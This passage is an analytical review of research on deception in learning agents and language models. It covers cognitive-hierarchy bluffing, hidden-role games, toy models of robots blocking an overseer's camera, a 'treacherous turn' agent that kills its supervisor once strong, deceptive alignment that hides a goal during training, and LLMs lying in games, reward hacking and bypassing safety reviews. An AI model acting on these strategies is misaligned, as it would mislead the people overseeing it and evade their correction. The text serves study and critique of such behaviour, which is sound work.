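- The level 0 seller works backwards from the first choice to the values that would explain it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning.
- The level 1 buyer simulates the level 0 seller, predicts the prices that would follow each choice, and makes the choice with the best total.
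- The level 2 seller interprets choices as those of a level 1 buyer, and the level 3 buyer simulates the level 2 seller.

These agents calculate their choices and play only once, so nothing here depends on a learning rate or an exploration schedule.

Alon and colleagues add some randomness to the buyer's choices, but the arithmetic is simpler without it. Without randomness, a level −1 buyer takes the apple exactly when its value exceeds its distance. If the buyer takes an apple 8 steps away, the level 0 seller infers a value of at least 8 and charges just under 8.

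Suppose instead that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A level −1 buyer walks to the orange and earns 0.5. The seller infers the orange is worth at least 9 and charges 9, so the buyer earns another 0.5, for a total of 1. A level 1 buyer eats the apple and loses 0.5. The seller now believes the apple is worth between 1 and 10, and its best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer buys the orange, gains 4.75 and finishes with 4.25.

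Alon and colleagues found that level 1 buyers take a fruit within about two steps regardless of how much they value it. They distort their choices less at greater distances. When the apple is 7 steps away, a level 1 buyer becomes more likely than not to choose it only when its value reaches about 7.5, instead of 7. The seller then underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and charges less for them.

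The buyer's reward doesn't refer to deception, whereas competing agents in earlier work by Strouse and colleagues earned a bonus for actions that revealed little about their goals. The designers gave the buyer an accurate model of the seller and the means to plan with it, and the buyer worked out which choices to distort. The buyer is at the top of Mitchell's scale because it plans its deception using a model of what the seller believes. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind alone doesn't produce this behaviour. The buyer also needs a reason to mislead, and it has one because a lower price helps it and hurts the seller.

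### What a sceptical seller can recover

The level 2 seller expects the bluff. If the apple is 1 step away and the buyer takes it, the choice is uninformative, so the seller charges 5 for each fruit. The seller raises the price of a nearby apple as its distance increases, but less than proportionally. But if the buyer passes up a nearer orange to reach the apple, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer values the apple highly, because a level 1 buyer would not do so otherwise.

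Alon and colleagues describe these interactions with three measures from information theory. The figures here are for the simplified version, with the apple 1 step away.

The mutual information between the buyer's values and its first choice measures how much the choice reveals about those values. It is 0.47 bits for a level −1 buyer and zero for a level 1 buyer, because a level 1 buyer always takes the apple.

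The second measure is how far the buyer's choice moves the seller's beliefs. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A level 0 seller's beliefs move by 0.15 bits after the buyer takes the apple and by 3.3 bits after it takes the orange. A level 2 seller's beliefs don't move after the buyer takes the apple, which Alon and colleagues call scepticism.

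The third is the divergence between what the buyer does and what the seller assumes it does. This measure helps distinguish deception from concealment. A level 1 buyer's choice gives neither seller any information, so the mutual information is zero in both cases. But only the level 0 seller has the wrong model of the buyer and draws a false conclusion.

Scepticism corrects the seller's beliefs but doesn't reveal the preferences the buyer hid. Averaged over all possible values, the seller in the simplified version earns 5.41 points from level −1 buyers, 4.99 when it believes the bluff, and 5.00 when it sees through it, so the buyer keeps almost everything it gained by hiding its preferences.

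A level 3 buyer can do little more than make small distortions when the fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise it has to behave like a level 1 buyer, because the level 2 seller would overcharge it for its preferred fruit if it did anything else. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in tasks like this one. The computation required keeps growing, and with ten possible models of the other agent, a level 3 agent has to solve on the order of 1,000 planning problems.

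Agents in this task lose no points for reasoning more deeply, which may favour deception. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) mathematically solves a model in which deeper reasoning lowers an individual's payoff but lets it deceive an opponent who reasons less deeply in some of their meetings. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating is less than the effective cost of deception.

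Too much scepticism also does harm. A level 2 seller always assumes that it faces a level 1 buyer, even if the buyer is naive. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents lost rewards because they came to believe that a guileless partner was trying to trick them. Scores could therefore fall after a modeller adds deeper reasoning, even if no agent in the simulation is deceptive.

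### Noticing an opponent that fits no model

A level 0 agent cannot represent a level 1 opponent, so it cannot work out how such an opponent is misleading it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the agent could still notice that something was wrong.

Their main example is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver has models of three simple senders. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as possible but differ in the minimum they insist on keeping. The receiver can push a greedy sender's offers up by rejecting low ones. Rejection has no effect on a random sender's offers, so the receiver does best to accept them all.

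A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by posing as random. It opens with a generous offer that a greedy sender would almost never make, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then sharply lowers its offers. The low offers don't change the receiver's belief, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so five offers of 0.1 in a row are as probable as any other sequence of five. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

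Alon, Barnby and colleagues gave the receiver two checks. One tests whether the offers look typical of the sender being modelled. For example, a long run of identical offers compresses into a much smaller file than random offers usually do. The other tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range that such a sender would normally produce. If none of the receiver's three models of the sender passes, it rejects every later offer. Both players then earn nothing, so a level 1 sender, which can predict this response, has a reason to avoid triggering it.

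The senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Stricter settings caused false alarms, in which the receiver broke off profitable games with truly random senders. Against one kind of deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half.

The designers supplied the checks, the threat and a sender that could simulate both, but the sender itself found a disguise that gave up more reward. The receiver limited the damage without ever learning what its opponent was doing. This defence worked because the opponent could foresee the threat, so the same checks might deter an urn learner, which has no foresight, much less.

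### Paying agents to mislead

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes a much larger world, inspired by party games such as Werewolf. The agents are soldiers on a grid, and each uses a neural network with memory. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier earns points for harvesting trees and has no stake in the conflict.

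Red soldiers can see six tiles away, and the others can see five. Red can also see which team a visible soldier belongs to. The others see only a colour that identifies each individual, so they have to infer teams from what they remember of each soldier's behaviour. The soldiers can only move and shoot, not send messages.

In half of the training runs, the red soldier earned a bonus for actions that would mislead others about its team. Aitchison and colleagues call this *Bayesian belief manipulation*. If an observer sees a red soldier take action *a*, Bayes's rule multiplies the observer's belief that the soldier is red by

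ρ = *P*(*a* | red) / Σ *P*(team) *P*(*a* | team),

where the sum runs over the three teams. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the soldier look less red.

Suppose the observer thinks all three teams equally likely. A red soldier would take a certain action 60% of the time, a green one 10% and a blue one 20%. The average is 30%, so ρ is 2. The observer's belief in "red" doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and the soldier loses 0.69 points. If red would take an action 10% of the time, green 50% and blue 30%, ρ is 1/3. The belief falls to 1/9 and the soldier gains 1.10 points. Aitchison and colleagues rescaled these bonuses so that they made up about a quarter of red's reward. The network also has to estimate what the observer thinks the soldier can see, because shooting towards the general reveals little to an observer who doesn't know the general is there.

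Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus and four without, each for 50 million game steps. By the end, blue soldiers assigned the correct teams an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. According to the paper, a blue soldier that knew only its own team and the size of each team would average 0.659. They conclude that deceptive red soldiers left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

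Four runs per condition are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% margins are 0.08 and 0.07, so both intervals include 0.659, and the difference of 0.09 between the two conditions has a margin of about 0.11. The bonus probably did make red harder to identify, but the size of the effect can't be determined from these runs.

Red benefited only slightly. On a scale from −10 to 10, its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and the gap appeared only at the end of training.

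Without the bonus, red soldiers didn't learn to mislead. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated how much deception helps red, or that an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. To find out which, someone could remove the bonus from the red soldiers trained with it and continue training them for a long time. If they stopped misleading others, the game was not rewarding deception enough. If they continued, the soldiers trained without the bonus had probably failed to discover an effective way to mislead.

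Green soldiers became increasingly deceptive during training, although they never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pose as green, that blue became hostile to green soldiers, and that green then had to hide its team to survive. If so, green should be more deceptive in the runs where red had the bonus. Green's behaviour is better evidence than red's that deception can arise from playing to win, since red's mainly shows that agents can learn to mislead when they are rewarded for it.

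### Worlds with an overseer

AI-safety researchers have been especially interested in agents that mislead a supervisor. In Armstrong's block world, a robot earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, but its designers want only one block there. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the episode when the first block goes in. Gwern's essay *AI Risk Demos* explains that each block earns the reward only with some probability, so the robot can improve its chances by pushing one block in front of the camera and then pushing several others into the hole.

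Blocking the camera is worthwhile only if the expected gain in reward exceeds the penalty for the extra moves. Suppose each block has a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1, and each move reduces the reward by 0.01. A second block raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, a gain of 0.09, so blocking the camera is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than nine extra moves. Otherwise the robot does best to obey. A reader of *Toy model of the AI control problem* recalled trying to make a similar demonstration behave deceptively and finding that, under its stated rules, the optimal move was to do what the humans wanted.

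The robot needs no concept of a camera or a human. In Armstrong's animated version, a program fills in a table with the value of every action by looking further and further ahead. At a depth of 32, it has the correct values for the most efficient plan. At 45, the whole table is correct, and the robot chooses the best plan from any starting position, including a deceptive plan where deception earns more. Armstrong supplied the faulty reward, the camera and its blind spot. The calculation found the moves that exploit them.

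A second scenario by Armstrong, based on a Zelda video game, illustrates the *treacherous turn*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. The agent, Link, collects hearts. A shopkeeper gives him hearts in exchange for work, but Link could get more by taking over the shopkeeper's heart machine. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* points out that precautions make misbehaviour harder but its consequences worse. Without a wall and a kill switch, Link can walk to the machine, but with them he can get the maximum reward only by killing the shopkeeper first.

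Michaël Trazzi turned this into a program with a six-by-four grid and 200-step episodes. For the first 100 steps, Link's bow kills the shopkeeper half the time, and he loses 10 points for each failed shot. After that, he has a bow that never fails. Each heart is worth 1 point. With the weak bow, an agent that keeps shooting until it succeeds fails once on average, so it loses an average of 10 points to get hearts worth 1 each. With the strong bow, killing the shopkeeper carries no penalty. A tabular Q-learning agent learned to work for the first half of each episode and kill the shopkeeper in the second.

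Trazzi supplied the rewards, the penalties and the exact moment when Link becomes stronger. The agent found when to switch, but it had no model of the shopkeeper and hid nothing from him. It learned through many episodes of killing him that doing so increased its reward, and a real overseer would have noticed long before training finished.

The smallest world of this kind has a single adjustable number. In each episode an agent outputs a number, and training tries to bring that output to 0. The agent has its own goal, θ, which starts at 0.8, and it wants the outputs in all episodes to be close to θ. Training changes the goal itself. The agent outputs *k*θ and chooses only *k*, so *k* = 1 means acting openly on its goal and *k* = 0 means hiding it completely. After each training episode,

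new θ = θ(1 − 2*k*²).

If the agent acts openly, its goal flips from 0.8 to −0.8. With *k* = 0.03, the goal barely changes, from 0.8 to 0.7986.

Suppose there are 20 training episodes, followed by 80 in which the goal can no longer change. In the last training episode, the agent does best to minimise

(1 − *k*)² + 80(2*k*²)².

The first term is what the agent loses now by hiding its goal, and the second is what it loses over the next 80 episodes if training has shifted that goal. The best choice is *k* ≈ 0.11, but in the first training episode it is only 0.03, because any shift adds to later shifts. The agent therefore hides its goal almost completely during training and acts on it afterwards, a pattern that AI-safety researchers call *deceptive alignment*.

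The modeller supplied nearly everything here, including a goal that extends beyond training, the update formula and the date when training ends. The agent doesn't learn, since the program solves the problem backwards from the last episode. But one result did surprise the modeller. When training continued for all 100 episodes, the agent began hiding its goal at *k* = 0.05, because training then changed the goal more slowly. The modeller had expected it to act on the goal early, while it still had it. Even with hiding, the goal fell to 0.08 by the end.

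### A treacherous turn that did not arise

*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) re-examines Trazzi's result. His Q-learner had memorised a single sequence of moves, which worked because the layout never changed. It failed completely if anything was different, such as Link's starting position.

Ashcraft and colleagues then tried neural networks, which usually cope better with variation. They randomised the layout and adjusted the rewards, aiming to make the treacherous behaviour more rewarding than honest work once Link had the strong bow. The networks still didn't learn it. After learning to work for the shopkeeper, they stopped exploring and never found the more rewarding alternative.

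No treacherous turn arose naturally in a second world either. This was one of Leike and colleagues' grid puzzles, in which a supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. In both worlds, Ashcraft and colleagues got the behaviour only by deliberately training it into the agents. These agents showed it in most tests, but Ashcraft and colleagues say clearly that it was not an actual treacherous turn.

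They suggest several reasons for the failure. For example, the important events may have been too rare to affect learning, or the small penalty for each step may have drowned out the other rewards. They didn't test these explanations separately.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

The agents with the trained-in behaviour serve as a positive control for the negative result. They show that a network of this kind can carry out the behaviour, so the learners did not fail to develop it for lack of capacity. If the adjusted rewards also favoured the behaviour, as intended, the learners most likely never found it.

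This can easily happen. Suppose a deceptive strategy is rewarded only if the agent makes ten particular moves in a row, with four options each time. An agent that moves at random will get all ten right about once in a million attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it has a 9% chance of trying the strategy even once, and one success may not be enough to learn from. An agent that has already settled on an honest routine tries other moves less often, so its chances are even lower.

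*AI Risk Demos* reports that a neural-network Q-learner needed perhaps 100,000 trials to learn to block the camera in Armstrong's world. Someone who stopped after 10,000 would probably have concluded that the agent was safe. *AI Risk Demos* also argues that an agent with a model of its world can find such a strategy by planning, without ever trying it. If so, watching the agent for early signs of the strategy would give no protection.

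A planner's behavior can also change abruptly. If its model leaves out the human supervisor's reactions, it finds no benefit in interfering with the supervisor and appears safe. Once the model includes those reactions, it may choose to interfere. More computing time can have a similar effect. In the essay's hypothetical example, a planner usually finds good strategies with 1,000 steps of search and bad ones with 10,000. The mechanism is the same as in Armstrong's table, where the robot's plans depend on how far ahead the program has looked.

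Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this problem. A thousand runs without deception show that it is rare for that learner, in that world, with that amount of training. They don't show that it would be rare for a learner that explores more or a planner that searches further. A negative result is more useful if the researcher has first calculated that deception would increase the agent's reward, shown that the agent is capable of it, and reported how many of the possible strategies the agent tried.

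## Giving language models the same small games

An urn learner never sees the payoff table of its game. It sends signals, and the points it earns change its counts of balls. By contrast, in most studies that put a language model into a small game, the researcher writes the rules and payoffs into a prompt, then works out what the model's answer would have earned. The model doesn't change, however often the researcher repeats the prompt.

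These studies are still the most direct check on the small learners, particularly when both play the same game.

### Eight models with a reason to exaggerate

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the sender's position in the Crawford and Sobel game. In each prompt, they gave the state (a number between 0 and 1), the bias, *b*, and the sender's goal, either as a payoff formula or in words, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12, and they used the same 200 random states for every model and bias. One version of the prompt was neutral, one included an instruction to maximise the sender's own payoff, and one included a reminder that honesty was important.

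Four of the models date from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, came out in 2026 and are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers planned 12,000 calls to the older four and fixed that plan before they collected any messages. The newer models and some extra prompts brought the total to 39,569 logged calls. Llama broke the format rules in 16.4% of its calls, so the researchers left it out of the averages, as their plan required.

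Without further guidance, the models reported the state plus their bias. When *b* was 0.12, a model that saw 0.50 typically reported 0.62. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. The table gives the mutual information between state and message as a share of its maximum.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
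| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

At the largest bias, the models revealed about 4.5 times as much information as the best two-cell equilibrium. Asking them to maximise their payoff instead of asking for honesty made almost no difference.

Adding a constant to every report hides no information, so a sender that followed this rule exactly would score 1 at every bias. The fall to 0.82 must therefore come from messages that departed from the rule or that the analysis misread.

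### Why revealing everything earned more

The receiver was a statistical rule, not a second model. The researchers fitted it after collecting the messages, to predict the state from the message. If every report is 0.12 too high, this receiver subtracts 0.12 and chooses the state exactly. The sender then loses *b*², or 0.014, the same as under full honesty, compared with 0.050 in the two-cell equilibrium. At *b* = 0.04, the equilibrium loss is about nine times the loss from revealing everything (0.0148 compared with 0.0016).

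Revealing everything earned the higher payoff against this receiver, so the results don't show that the models would give up any payoff to be honest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the next experiment should use a setting where vagueness earns the higher payoff.

The comparison applies to a sender that follows the same messaging rule every time. Once the receiver has learned to subtract 0.12, a sender that sees 0.50 could report 0.74 once and get exactly the 0.62 it wants, which is why exact reports cannot last in equilibrium. The models could not see what the receiver did, and they never began exaggerating further to offset the subtraction.

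A sender would also report the state plus the bias if it expected the receiver to believe every number. Such a receiver would choose 0.62 and be misled every time, and the sender would lose nothing. The study's title calls the models truthful, but its measure shows only how much a well-calibrated reader could recover from their reports. The reports were false whenever the bias was above zero, and whether they count as functional deception depends on how the receiver interprets them.

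### Telling the models how many cells to use

In a further test, the prompt also stated how many cells the most informative equilibrium has and that these cells are intervals. The researchers then checked how often each model's message named a correct cell:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias.
- GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%.
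- The four older models almost never did.

Some answers matched the equilibrium closely. At *b* = 0.04, GPT-5.5 switched messages at 0.1803 and 0.5118, where the equilibrium has cuts at 0.18 and 0.51. But no model adopted the equilibrium without the hint. With the hint, the sender's loss rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as the algebra suggests.

A model might name the right cell without working out the equilibrium, because the formula for the cells is standard and may have been in its training data. To test whether the models were calculating or just complying with the prompt, the researchers also gave them a number of cells that was two too high, which makes the equilibrium impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a cell of the true partition in 9% to 35% of messages. Every other model did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 usually complied, sending labels such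 as "Interval 9", so its earlier success could have come from calculation or from filling in a familiar formula.

Confusion about the players' interests probably doesn't explain the reasoning models' behaviour. In separate questions, they correctly gave both the receiver's ideal action and their own in 41 of 45 cases. The older models did so in 39 of 60.

### A decoder that produced a false result

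The hint experiment at first appeared to show the opposite. The planned analysis took the first number in each message and used a single linear formula to predict the state from it. This works when every message is a bare number, but after the hint the same model might send "Interval 7" in one round, an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 in another, and a plain number in a third. The analysis took 7 and 0.51 from the first two and put them on the same scale.

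At *b* = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the boundaries of the correct seven-cell partition to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. But the decoder initially found only two cells and an information share of 0.17. After the correction, it found six cells and an information share of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. Anyone who trusted the first result would have concluded that one of the most capable models could not produce the partition.

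The method for counting cells had a separate fault. It added the squared prediction errors for the 200 states to a penalty of 5.3 for each cell, and chose the number of cells with the lowest total. For a perfectly honest sender, which reveals everything, the total is 22.0 with one cell, 14.8 with two and 17.8 with three, so the method would have reported two cells. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed this by scaling the errors to the noise in the data.

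Another decoder used only *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings don't preserve the value of a number such as 0.0592 well, so this decoder made nearly full revelation look like babbling.

The corrected decoder treats intervals, plain numbers and labels separately. The researchers also added a check that needs no fitting. This program searches each message for an interval and compares it with the true cells. Choosing the analysis in advance had not prevented the error, and the fitted decoder gave no sign of it. This problem hardly arises with urn learners, because a researcher can read the code directly from the counts.

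### How the models compare with Q-learners

Messages carried less information as the bias grew, both for Condorelli and Furlan's Q-learners and for these language models. The Q-learners usually ended at or near an equilibrium, but the language models revealed far more information than any equilibrium of the continuous game allows.

The language models also communicated differently from the Q-learners. The Q-learners became vaguer by using one message for several neighbouring states, whereas the language models used a rule that gives every state its own message and lost information only when they departed from it. The two declines may therefore have different causes, which makes the fact that both occurred weaker evidence for a shared mechanism.

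The exact levels are not comparable because, at low bias, full honesty is an equilibrium on Condorelli and Furlan's six-state grid but not in the continuous game.

The biased sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations is a closer match. It inflated its reports to a receiver that could discount them, and it also conveyed more information than the best equilibrium would allow. But it learned to exaggerate from rewards and kept changing its signaling code, while the language models added their bias from the start. Telling a model after every round what the receiver had chosen would show whether its 0.62 would rise to 0.74.

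People may be a better comparison. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people who play the game in the laboratory also convey less as interests diverge, and often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. The models' training, largely on human writing, might explain the resemblance, but the study doesn't test this.

### Choosing A and announcing B

In the Crawford and Sobel game, a message can be inflated and still reveal everything. False statements are easier to identify in a game with two actions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, by Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen, uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chooses A or B, then writes a message to the other player, who chooses last. Suppose the model wants a match and has chosen A. If it announces B and the other player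 believes it, that player will choose A to avoid a match, and the model will win.

Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, the Claude 3 family, Llama 3 and the open models Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. Each model played 144 times in each of five conditions, for 12,960 trials in total. The researchers did not ask for deception in any of the prompts.

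Two comparisons test whether false announcements depend on the payoffs. In one, every outcome pays zero, so a model gains nothing by misleading its opponent. In the other, the opponent has already chosen, so the message cannot affect that choice. The same 11 models misstated their choice significantly more often in the standard game than in either of these conditions. These models were therefore not simply mixing up their choices and messages at random, because such errors should have been equally common in all three conditions.

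The results were weaker for the stag hunt, a cooperative game in which both players do best if both choose A, and B is the safe choice. Only four models misstated their choice more often in matching pennies than in this game. The models announced A and chose B in 244 stag hunt trials, but did the reverse in only 66. A player might announce A and choose B to encourage its partner to cooperate while protecting itself in case the partner doesn't.

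Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false announcements in eight models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still made them at a fairly high rate. Such a sentence changes none of the payoffs, and it could not affect a Q-learner, which has no input that could receive it.

The highest rate of false announcements in matching pennies was about 50%. At that rate, the opponent learns nothing from the message, as in the babbling equilibrium of the hostile two-box game. If a model lied only 10% of the time, an opponent who believed it would be right in most rounds and misled in a few. So a higher lying rate doesn't necessarily mean more successful deception. The experiment records the models' announcements and choices, but not whether anybody believes the announcements.

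Taylor and Bergen also found that models with higher scores on a test of causal reasoning tended to respond more to the incentive to mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.57 when the zero-payoff game was the baseline. Versions of Qwen3 and Mistral trained for reasoning misstated their choices much more often than versions without that training. Size alone did not explain the pattern within the Gemma 3 family. These comparisons involve only 17 models that differ in many ways, and Taylor and Bergen describe the evidence as correlational.

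### Promises over ten rounds

Only a repeated game can show whether agents become more honest once others have seen them lie. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Each agent then rated how much it trusted the others, and the next round's prompt included these ratings. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, released between April 2025 and February 2026. The study covered six games and ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

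How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game, so a single "lying rate" for any of these models would mean little. In groups where every agent used the same model, the rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama, and from 0% to 61.9% for Claude.

Even within one game, models that break their announcements at the same rate can behave in opposite ways. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally after each has ordered a cheap or an expensive meal. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each earns 3 points. One person who switches to the expensive meal earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to order the expensive meal, which earns each person 2. GPT-5.2 and Llama both ordered a different meal from the one they had announced in more than 96% of cases. The GPT agents all ordered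 expensive meals and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99. Llama's false announcements didn't leave the group worse off, so it would be odd to call them deceptive under most definitions that require harm to the receiver.

The rate of broken announcements also changed during play. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to between 33% and 38%. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these changes came from the accumulating record in the prompt. Shi and colleagues caution that the changes may reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategic learning.

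When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, about 90% of first-round announcements were false, but by the fourth round none were. All of the agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each throughout, so the change to honest announcements didn't affect anyone's score.

Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to treat the announcements as commitments. A lone Llama agent averaged 0.82 points among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. It did worse when it announced last, because it then heard more promises that the others would not keep. The large gaps were mostly specific to this game, where the others can profit directly from one agent's cooperation.

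In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaks matched the agent's private plan. This seems to be evidence of premeditation, but the planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent intends to do and what it will say in public, which may itself suggest that the two can differ. The plan is also text that the model generated, and it may not describe how the model chose its action. Shi and colleagues therefore call the premeditation self-reported, and warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

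### Declarations of war

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a larger world with 20 agents, all using GPT-5 mini, a model from August 2025. Each agent manages industry and military forces and can attack one neighbour per turn, for up to 40 turns. The agents also draw on a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out. In some conditions, each agent declares whom it will attack next, if anyone.

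The share of false declarations was 44% when the prompts did not mention lying and 65% when they explicitly permitted it. The researchers conclude that permission amplifies an existing tendency towards deception.

But they counted every mismatch between a declaration and the agent's action on the next turn as a lie. Before that turn, other agents could attack, build up forces or weaken themselves. An agent that dropped a planned attack because its target had become stronger would count as a liar, so the 44% mixes deception with changes of mind. Asking some agents to record their next move privately would help separate the two. If these private forecasts were also wrong 40% of the time, changes of mind could explain most of the 44%.

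Most of the false declarations were threats that an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different neighbour from the one it had named. Promising peace and then attacking, the clearest case of misleading a victim, accounted for only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Permission to lie doubled the share of attacks on an unannounced target from 17% to 34% but hardly affected broken promises of peace.

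The difference between 44% and 65% is more informative than either number, because changes of plan should affect both conditions. But the roughly 18,700 declarations are not independent observations, because they came from agents interacting within a much smaller number of runs. The result also comes from only one model and one set of prompts. Bhandary and colleagues, who produced the study at a workshop, list its dependence on prompts and the absence of learning among its limitations.

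### Grid puzzles written as text

Researchers have also put language models in the grid worlds that Leike and colleagues built for small agents. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designer actually wanted. In some worlds the two agree, and the difficulty is to act well under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. In others they differ, so an agent can collect plenty of reward while doing the wrong thing.

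*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives models nine of these worlds as text. Each model played 100 episodes from five random seeds and could see the last four steps. Nearly all of the actions were valid, so failures to follow the interface's rules cannot explain the results. In one episode, a model noted in its written reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, then continued to exploit the reward this way. The written reasoning makes this behaviour easier to notice than it would be in a Q-learner, which would have left only a table of values.

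These worlds mostly test whether an agent pursues the wrong reward, which it can do without misleading anyone. The world closest to testing deception has a supervisor who is sometimes absent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns this world into an office task, in which an agent reviewing compliance can take advantage of an auditor's absence. Another of the paper's five text scenarios replaces an off switch with a safety review that the agent can bypass while deploying software.

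The scenarios keep the reward structure of the corresponding grid worlds and change only the story, so the algebra is the same for both. A Q-learner given only numbered states and actions would learn the same policy in each. If a language model cheats on the grid but not in the office, or the other way round, its behaviour depends on the wording as well as on the payoffs.

### When payoffs change the model

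In all of these studies, the models read about rewards, but their weights didn't change in response. By contrast, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on the results of simulated competition. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes its agents as evolving, but only their written instructions changed. Whether the weights change matters for any comparison with Q-learners, whose stored values change after every reward.

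| Study | Models | What carries over between plays |
|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Eight, from 2024 to 2026 | Nothing |
| Taylor and Bergen | Eighteen, from 2023 to 2025 | Nothing |
| Shi and colleagues | Three, from 2025 and 2026 | Trust ratings in the prompt |
| Bhandary and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, from 2025 | The state of the game and earlier declarations |
| Ying and colleagues | Six, from 2025 | Rewritten instructions |
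| El and Zou | Two small models, from 2024 and 2025 | Changes to the weights |

By October 2026, developers had released successors to most of these models, so the rates describe particular versions.

El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with about eight billion parameters. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to make the winning pitch more likely. This resembles the urn rule, because it reinforces the winner and discards the loser. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The tasks with election statements and social media posts worked the same way. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

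Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the new messages for falsehoods and other harmful content. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. According to the abstract, for example, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. The 14% is a relative increase. The share of Llama's sales pitches with misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 test products. If the pitches were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points, so this change could easily be due to chance.

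The two headline figures, a 6.3-point gain in Llama's win rate and a 14% rise in misrepresentation, also come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches alone produced the 6.3-point gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The method that also used customer comments produced the 14% rise and a 5.9-point gain in win rate. The abstract's election figures similarly combine results from two different models.

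Qwen's social media posts provide much stronger evidence. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% under the second method, an increase of about 32 posts. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% on the same task. The payoffs were the same for both, so the effect of training depended on the model. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much of this difference is luck. Picking the winners at random would show whether any extra training on the model's own messages has a similar effect.

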